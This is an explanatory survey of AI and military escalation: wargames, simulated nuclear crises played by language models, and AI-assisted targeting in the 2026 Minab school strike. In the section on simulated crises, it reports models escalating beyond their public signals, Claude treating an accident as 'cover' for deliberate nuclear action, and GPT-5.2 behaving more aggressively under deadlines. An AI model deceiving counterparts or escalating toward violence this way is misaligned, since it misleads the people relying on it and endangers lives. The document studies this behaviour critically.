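Suppose *k* is 1.1, so each side answers every attack with one that is only 10 percent stronger. A government might choose this setting to show firmness, or a force might intend an equal response but overestimate the attack. Suppose also that leaders need ten minutes to learn what is happening and change the orders.

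| Time between moves | Moves in 10 minutes | Strength if *k* = 1.1 | Strength if *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 6.7 | 0.12 |

With a reply every five minutes, the leaders find that the latest move is 21 percent stronger than the first. With a reply every 30 seconds, they find that it is 6.7 times as strong, although neither side has replied more than 10 percent harder than the other. To keep the rise to 21 percent at the faster pace, they would have to step in after one minute.

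However, faster machines are dangerous in this model only when *k*, the strength of each reply relative to the last move, is above 1. If *k* is 0.9, the exchange dies down, and faster replies make it die down sooner. After 20 moves, 12 percent of the original strength is left.

One side can damp the exchange alone if it holds back by more than the other overreacts. If one side always replies at 1.1 times the strength of the last move and the other at 0.8 times, each pair of replies multiplies the strength by 0.88, and after 20 moves it is down to 28 percent of its original level. The restrained side would have to accept some losses without fully answering them, which it could do only if its forces would survive. The enemy might also take restraint for weakness and hit harder, which would raise its own *k*.

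The model also assumes that *k* stays the same. In practice, forces run short of weapons, and leaders may ignore ten provocations but go to war over the eleventh, particularly if it kills people.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines how people might use such machines. Its wargame set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all of them had many autonomous systems. Human players decided how much to leave to the machines. Fukuda describes the game turn by turn.

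China had a central AI system called Laoshi to advise its commanders. China began by announcing that it would impose its will on the region, and the Americans responded with a cyberattack that cut one of its aircraft carriers off from Laoshi. The attack did little harm because the carrier was old-fashioned and didn't depend much on the system. The United States and Japan then set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous and held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, while China watched without intervening.

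China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the advice of its AI. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then took a harder line, using submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two countries decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.

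China answered with a full missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets. The fleets used their missile defences but still suffered some damage and casualties. They then withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

Fukuda gives two causes for the escalation. First, the Americans did not understand the blockade's purpose because a machine had suggested it. Second, China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk, while its opponents saw a campaign they had to stop. This is inadvertent escalation of the kind Posen described, with uncrewed aircraft and ships in place of radars and missile submarines.

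RAND concluded more broadly that the danger depended on how each side divided roles between people and machines. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines where fighting might start, so mistakes were less likely and destroyed equipment when they happened. China relied more on machines for decisions while its own people were exposed. This was the most dangerous arrangement, because a hasty decision could get people killed and create pressure to retaliate. The American and Japanese arrangement also had a drawback, since it left China to decide when to escalate.

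One finding in RAND's summary is that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". Fukuda's account supports this less than one might expect, because its turning points are a baffling blockade and a decision to sink a crewed submarine, and people could have taken hours over either. The game is better evidence that automation makes an opponent's intentions hard to read than that it can cause a flash war.

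The wargame was also played only once. Nobody repeated it with the same players and ordinary crewed forces, so nobody can say whether they would have escalated anyway. RAND calls the study exploratory, and Fukuda notes that results depend on who takes part. Reviewers in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, found that most wargames described as analytical had too few runs and controls to support statistical conclusions. Planners can use a wargame to find an overlooked way that a war could start, but not to estimate how likely it is.

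### The case that AI can steady a crisis

In *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make the same complaint about the whole literature on AI and escalation. They argue that writers on "flash wars" have relied on scenarios and illustrative games without testing their claims. They also think these writers overlook a benefit of AI. Governments often blunder into conflict because they know too little about each other, and software that interprets more information could reduce that uncertainty.

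They tested part of this in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised an invented country, Green, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with its nuclear-armed rival, Purple. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups with identical briefings, except that only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces. Over three rounds Purple moved from a dispute to limited strikes, and then to a wide conventional attack that hit Green's early-warning radars.

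In the first round, the two groups chose equally forceful responses on average. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, and nobody used military measures alone. After each military response, the groups also gave similar ratings of the risk that it would lead to nuclear escalation. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to steady a crisis as to make it worse.

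But not knowing about the rival's AI did change some decisions. In the first round, the informed group chose the mildest kind of signal, mostly diplomacy and intelligence gathering, ten times, while the uninformed group chose it four times. In the third round, the uninformed group hit back significantly harder with conventional weapons. Its players hoped a strong blow would end the fighting and make up for what they didn't know. CSIS warns that testing a rival's capabilities in this way could be a new source of inadvertent escalation.

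Some players also warned that if Green cut Purple's communications, Purple's software would have to work from old data, and its advice would get worse just when Purple's leaders most needed it.

With only 29 players, the study could miss a fairly large effect, so its finding of no difference in nuclear risk is weak evidence that there is none. CSIS acknowledges that the study needs more players and a version in which the rival has no AI. Without that version, the study can show what happens when people know more or less about a rival's AI, but not whether AI makes crises safer.

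A bigger gap for the flash-war argument is that no automated system in the wargame reacted to another. The organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever the players did, and people made all of Green's decisions. The study is good evidence that experienced officials look for ways to slow a crisis down when they have time, but it does not test what happens when they lack that time.

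### Drones and ships without crews

Two automated forces are probably most likely to meet at sea, where American and Chinese vessels already operate close together. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart explains that existing rules for such meetings often make no sense for a vessel without a crew. Some require lookouts around the clock, and others cover only ships and aircraft with people on board.

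In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone down into the Black Sea, and no war followed. That fits RAND's view that people find the loss of a machine easier to accept. This acceptance also gives a government a reason to take more risks with its rival's machines, as China did in the wargame.

Automation might even prevent some clashes. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that fire on anything that comes within a set distance. If the weapons work predictably and the approaching fleet knows it, the blockade acts as a tripwire. Both sides know that coming too close will draw fire, and the blockade has no nervous captain who might fire too early. The blockade becomes much more dangerous if neither side is sure how the weapons will behave. A navy would find it hard to prove to a rival that its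 weapons are predictable, because revealing how the software chooses targets would also show the rival how to fool it.

Recent research has focused more on what these vessels could do for one side than on what happens when two fleets of them meet. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on an Atlantic Council wargame about long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. The drones looked promising for surveillance and for massed attacks in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait and would help without being decisive. Their usefulness depended on deploying them in large numbers, which would also mean more encounters with whatever China sends into the same waters. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American leaders to limit fully autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, partly for fear of escalation.

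Shugart tested possible rules in a wargame about a crisis in the South China Sea, in which both the United States and China had large uncrewed forces. The experts who played it concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own machines even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke the rules. Shugart thinks the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vessels to behave that way anyway. Such rules would remove one of the two sources of dangerous behaviour, though they would not make Chinese machines any more predictable.

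## Language models playing national leaders in simulated nuclear crises

People made the choices in the RAND and CSIS wargames. Since 2024, several research groups have had large language models make them instead, because a model can play hundreds of games in hours and because governments may start asking models for advice in a crisis. Almost every game ended in nuclear use in some of these studies and almost none did in others, and researchers disagree about why.

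Two studies from 2024 started the debate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the details of the scenario altered the models' choices.

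Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current systems. Lamparth's study is still useful because it had human players, unlike the later tests described here.

### Payne's crisis game

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer and more elaborate game that set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

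The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, 16 army divisions and a cautious young president who worries about looking weak. Beta has 347 warheads, 140 divisions and an unpredictable, risk-taking premier. Each of the seven scenarios gives them a reason for conflict. In one, allies are watching to see whether their protector backs down. In others, the two race for the last deposits of rare minerals, or one believes the other is about to launch a nuclear attack.

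In each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecasts the opponent's next move, because both sides move at the same time. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Each side then sees what the other signalled and did. The models can still see the last five turns, and serious deceptions for longer.

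The models choose from 30 actions that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to where they started, and 11 escalate without nuclear weapons. The other ten involve nuclear weapons, from an announcement that their use is "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action has a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models receive only the descriptions.

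The side whose action has the higher number generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap is larger. A lead of five points wins the game outright. If the scenario has a deadline, the side ahead at that point wins.

The game also includes random accidents. When a model takes a nuclear-level action, the software has a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. The chance depends on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The software tells only the affected side about the accident, so the opponent sees the higher action with no indication that it was unintended.

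### How far the models went

The table shows the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each of four levels. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two, so one appearance changes a rate by about seven percentage points.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | 100% (14) | 100% (14) | 93% (13) |
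| Tactical nuclear use (450 or higher) | 86% (12) | 79% (11) | 64% (9) |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or higher) | 64% (9) | 29% (4) | 36% (5) |
| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0% (0) | 7% (1) | 14% (2) |

The bottom row is a weak basis for ranking the models because each made so few appearances. A model with a 10 percent chance of going to full nuclear war in each appearance would still avoid it in all 14 appearances about 23 percent of the time.

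In roughly 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight concessions, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting lines, which happened 45 times.

Nuclear threats seldom made the opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions. For actions at 450 or higher, the main text gives a rate of 18 percent and an appendix gives 14 percent. Two such models facing each other could both keep escalating, each trying to make the other back down.

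The models also misled each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which includes most of the lesser nuclear options, it escalated further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

### What the 95 percent figures mean

People have confused two 95 percent figures from this study, one for nuclear signalling and the other for tactical nuclear use. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first figure and quotes Payne giving the second. The paper reports both, and the data are consistent with both.

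According to the table, the models reached the level of nuclear signalling in 41 of their 42 appearances. Both sides therefore reached it in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent, and at least one side did in every game. But signalling can mean no more than announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

The table alone does not show how many games reached tactical use. GPT-5.2's game against itself never rose above signalling, so the maximum is 20 of 21 games (95 percent), which is the figure Payne reports. However, the label "tactical use" is misleading. It covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats against cities, at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. It also covers actions that reached 450 or higher only because of an accident. Models may therefore have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 95 percent of games, and Payne gives no separate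 figure for deliberate use.

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, both times because an accident raised its choice to that level. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below full nuclear war, and in the other a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, three steps below. Writing that it chose full nuclear war is a second common mistake, and an understandable one, because the same error appears in several of the paper's own footnotes, which contradict the main text. In a shorter account for the university's website, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that all-out strikes happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". Gemini made the deliberate choice on the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been warned that the other was about to strike first.

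Even with this correction, GPT-5.2 was not harmless. In the second game it had already decided to fire several nuclear weapons, and it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

The game generated accidents at odds Payne had set, and they happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. They were not mistakes by the models, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI system would launch something by mistake.

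After an accident, the software told the affected model what had happened and prompted it to consider explaining this to its opponent, but no model ever did. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. The opponents treated accidents as aggression. Payne compares this to the human habit of blaming other people's character for things that circumstances caused.

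That result is worrying because a quick, believable explanation is one of the few things that can stop an accident from becoming a war. But the game gave models a reason to stay quiet about accidents, because its rules rewarded gaining ground and an opponent who thinks you are reckless may give ground. A real government would also have to consider what happens after the crisis, while the game ended there.

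### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 played very differently in them.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Appearances at 450 or higher | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

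GPT-5.2 signalled and showed restraint in games without a deadline and slowly lost, but when there was a deadline it often held back until near the end and then struck. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright. On the last turn of another game, a race for minerals, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It carried out a limited nuclear strike and won that game too.

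If this pattern is real, a model could pass a safety test with no time limit and behave quite differently under an ultimatum. Claude's average level of escalation hardly changed between games with and without a time limit, so testing one model would not show how another reacts.

The comparison is flawed, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the player was told that the enemy might launch within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the player was told that its government faced destruction and that it had to consider all options. Either text might make a model more likely to use nuclear weapons, even without a deadline.

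The minerals race scenario is better evidence for the effect of a deadline. Its text does not mention nuclear weapons or threaten anybody's survival, yet GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in both games it played there. Payne also mentions, without giving figures, that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds with the first-strike scenario when nobody enforced the deadline. The obvious next step is to run each scenario with and without its deadline.

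### Tests in which models held back

Six months earlier, Payne had found something quite different in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), which tested five models on a series of single decisions, some of them about military crises. The models could negotiate for a guaranteed half point, match the opponent's move for an even chance of one point, or escalate for a one-in-four chance of two points. Each option was worth half a point on average.

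In three scenarios written in English, the models escalated once in more than 700 decisions, but they took moderate risks more often when the text described them as losing. In a border dispute, they matched the opponent in about a third of decisions when they stood to gain and three-quarters when they stood to lose. In a French version of the same dispute, they escalated in 3 to 6 percent of decisions. They were much bolder when advising a coach whose team was losing a championship, picking the riskiest play 86 percent of the time.

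Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's studies, so a change of model cannot explain all of the difference between them. In the earlier study, escalating brought no higher average reward and failed completely three times out of four. In the later game, the more forceful move gained territory.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is much larger. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put questions about nuclear policy to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model advises a named nuclear-armed state and chooses between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

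Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were far more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model. This combined share averaged 31 percent when the models advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use.

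The benchmark's 2 percent and the 95 percent in Payne's game differ so widely partly because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games, each of which contained many choices. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. A chance of about 9 percent per choice would be enough to reach 95 percent. Choices in a real crisis are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but the arithmetic shows how a small chance of disaster in each decision adds up over a long crisis.

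The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked such a question once would get a confident answer and no sign that asking again might produce a very different one.

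### Where the escalation comes from

Payne attributes the behaviour mostly to the models themselves. He describes Claude as a calculating hawk, Gemini as a madman and GPT-5.2 as Jekyll and Hyde. The best evidence is that different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. When allies were testing a leader's resolve, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities and finished within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, even though one of them was slowly losing territory. The benchmark supports this, because its models' escalation differed by more than chance would explain in 27 of 28 pairwise comparisons.

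But some of this "personality" came from the script. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but Beta's profile describes the premier as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado". Claude wrote in similar terms when it played Beta. Payne responds that each model played both countries and behaved consistently in both roles. The script cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 never treated unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so in 29 percent of turns.

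The labels also may not apply to other questions. In the benchmark, a newer version of Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. On this view, the training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but a deadline could overcome that reluctance. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

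A different explanation looks to the texts that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and they keep their doubts for private meetings that no model can read about. (Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the idea that human feedback makes models keener to escalate, which is nearly the reverse of what he proposes.)

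Differences in how models behave across languages fit this explanation. Payne's models escalated more in French than in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. But the training texts cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 was so cautious in one of Payne's studies and so aggressive in the other. The texts may shape what a model does once something else has pushed it to escalate.

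The game itself could explain why models escalate. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, stumbled on this possibility when the models in their simulation didn't start a war. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

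| Test | What the player was trying to do | Possible moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, single decisions | Gain or protect an advantage | List of 3 | Top option chosen once in over 700 decisions in English |
| Payne, crisis game | Gain territory and win | List of 30 | An action at 450 or higher in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Whatever it decided | Its own words | No war, some nuclear demonstrations |
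| League and Dawson, third version | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | Its own words | Nuclear use |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Recommend a course of action | List of 5 | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no fixed goals and no list of moves, and they say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

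Their results give a reason to suspect that the goal mattered more than the list, since Red used nuclear weapons in the third version without having a list to choose from. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues also supports this. When they let models reject all the options and write their own recommendation, the models did so in 40 of 136 answers, across all types of question. Reviewers matched 28 of the 40 to the model's usual choice. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. A fixed list seems to distort the answers somewhat, but not enough to make a cautious model reckless.

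Payne's rules set a goal and also reward nuclear use directly. A threat to destroy cities gains no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat until somebody has taken an action at 450 or higher, after which it counts in full. The models did not see the numbers, but they could see who gained territory after each turn and learn from it.

On present evidence, the goal probably has the largest effect on whether models escalate, and the choice of model affects how soon and how far they escalate. The two copies of GPT-5.2 that played 40 turns had the same rules and rewards as the other models but did not respond to them.

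### An experiment to settle it

League and Dawson propose a test that would need only a few hundred games. It would use one scenario and one fixed version of a model. The game would have four versions, which would separately vary two things: whether players choose their own aims or are ordered to win, and whether they pick moves from a list or write their own.

If the order to win causes the escalation, both versions with that order should turn nuclear, and if the list causes it, both versions with a list should. If all four turn nuclear, the cause lies in the model or in a part of the scenario they share. Three hundred games would put 75 in each version, enough to distinguish a gap of about 16 percentage points between any two versions from chance.

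Repeating the experiment with other models would show how much the results depend on the model. Running more games with the same model would not show this, because any bias built into it would recur in every game. The influence of training texts is harder to test. Researchers could train an open model further on histories of negotiated settlements and wars that ended short of victory, then compare its play with the original's. Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more on those subjects anyway, partly because models will be trained on what they write.

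Another problem is that a model may be repeating history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. Payne's two countries are recognisable versions of Kennedy's America and Khrushchev's Soviet Union, but a model that was only copying the Cuban missile crisis should have ended its games without a nuclear strike.

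### Ways to reduce escalation

These studies suggest several changes that might make a model's advice less dangerous. The most promising is to leave the goal open, because League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out until Red had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. An official could ask a model for several ways to end a crisis and the drawbacks of each, instead of asking how to win by a deadline.

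The wording of the background also matters, though less. Jensen and colleagues added a warning that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and none chose them significantly less often. GPT-5.2's increase was 4 points, which is small compared with its change of behaviour in Payne's games. This suggests that alarming language alone did not cause that change.

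Asking a model the same question several times would expose unstable advice but would not make the advice good. In the benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

No one has properly tested any of this as a safeguard. A government facing a real ultimatum can't remove the deadline as researchers can in a game, and an official with orders to win will probably pass them on to the model.

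### Advice is different from command

In all of these games, the model's choice became the country's action. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and they are more likely to be used as advisers. The outcome would then depend on the person receiving the advice, and none of these later studies included such a person.

A leader advised to threaten a nuclear strike could ignore the advice, or be alarmed enough to turn to diplomacy. A tired leader could also accept it because the reasoning looked thorough. Even if the leader rejects the advice, a nuclear threat listed beside four milder options may start to look like an ordinary choice. Jensen and colleagues worry about this because their models suggested threatening to use nuclear weapons much more readily than using them.

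Panda and Reddie argue that games between models reveal something about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Human players bring professional habits, institutional loyalties and fear, and they can explain afterwards what they were thinking. League and Dawson agree that such games mainly reveal how models behave, but they think this behaviour is worth studying because people and AI may make future decisions together.

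To learn how leaders would act with a model advising them, researchers would need to run the simulations with people as the leaders. They could give teams of experienced officials the same crisis and randomly assign some teams a model as an adviser, while the others had only human advisers. They could then compare how much the two groups escalated. They would also have to record what each model recommended, to see how often the officials followed it. The study would also supply the human baseline that the benchmark lacks, without which nobody can tell whether a model that recommends nuclear threats in a fifth of crises is more aggressive than the officials it would advise.

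## The strike on a school in Minab, 2026, and AI-assisted targeting

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officers had used AI software to prepare the day's targets, and the school was among them because of a database entry that was years out of date. Because people maintained that database, the debate since then has been about how much the AI contributed to the strike.

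### A school listed as a naval base

The school building once stood inside a compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had separate entrances by early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation. By 2018 the images showed a soccer pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies heavily on unnamed officials. Military Times mentions that the school also had its own website.

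At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a software tool that was not linked to the database the armed forces use to choose targets. Colleagues reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected the database entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When planners prepared for war, the database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

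The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, as parents hurried to fetch their children because the war had begun. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons, aged seven and eight, both died in the strike, told the Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards.

The exact death toll is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a count by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV of 168 dead, including 123 children. Military Times attributes a total of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials. *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, gives 175 dead, including 26 female teachers. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 Democrats cites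 reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children.

Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites Iranian state media for a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has also spoken of 168 children, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*. Other counts put the number of children at about 120, so some of these accounts may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

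### The unpublished inquiry

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the American military headquarters for the Middle East, ordered an inquiry in March. The investigators submitted their report in April, but Centcom withheld it. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

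The Pentagon had apparently still not published the report as of 22 November. According to Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel linked to Hezbollah, The Atlantic that day listed the reason for the strike among the questions the administration had not answered (*The Atlantic accuse l'administration Trump de cacher des informations sur la guerre*).

Centcom also let only a handful of its own officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, Cohen reports, although commanders still bombing Iran might have used the interviews to avoid a similar mistake. As of early July, nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

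Outsiders can check part of this account using commercially available satellite images. Eight munitions experts reviewed a video of a missile hitting a building near the school. The missile appeared to be a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had committed a war crime by failing to take feasible precautions to verify the target.

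Unnamed officials are the only source for what happened inside the American targeting system, including the 2019 note, the trust that officers placed in AI and the lack of a civilian-harm review. The senators' letter and a separate letter from Senator Tim Kaine, Kaine (2026), repeat some of these claims but take them from the press, so neither independently confirms them. The claim that the data were outdated is the best supported, because the Post, CNN and Bloomberg all found sources for it. President Trump has conceded that old intelligence may have been involved, though he also told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

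### From a database entry to a missile

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. Either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. The entry for Minab was therefore unlikely to be the only bad one.

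Planners choose places from this stock that serve the aims of an operation. For the first day of the war, they wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. Analysts can then "vet" a target by checking whether the intelligence about it is still accurate. Vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether Centcom did it. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it before the first day of a campaign.

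Lawyers also examine the target, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Reviewers normally check the target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images, according to Albergotti's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Nobody has established whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab. After approval, a crew receives the coordinates and launches the weapon.

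Several groups of people were supposed to check the target before the strike. The officials' account is consistent with a common-cause failure, in which all of them relied on the same database entry. Confidence that the site was military stayed high from stage to stage, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings in The New Indian Express.

A civilian-harm team might have brought in outside information, since such teams map where civilians live and gather. The Pentagon had expanded these teams after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Hegseth then cut them, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on the team reviewed Minab. The officials do not know whether a review would have identified the school.

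### What Maven and Claude did

The main software used in this process is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, so that officers can plan a strike in one program. According to the Post, during preparations for the war it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Preparing a list of proposed targets once took staff hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

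Reports differ on how Anthropic's language model Claude was used within Maven. Albergotti describes a modest role, quickly scanning and summarising documents. Military Times writes that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these accounts shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab entry. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

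If a model summarised an outdated file, it would have repeated the file's error in fluent prose. If it also wrote the legal justification, it might have given the lawyer a persuasive argument based on the same error, weakening a check that was supposed to be separate.

Maven may not have proposed the site. The United States had been preparing target lists for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the building was not already on one. Officials in the Los Angeles Times account say the site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If both accounts are right, Maven prioritised a site that people had mistakenly treated as a target years earlier.

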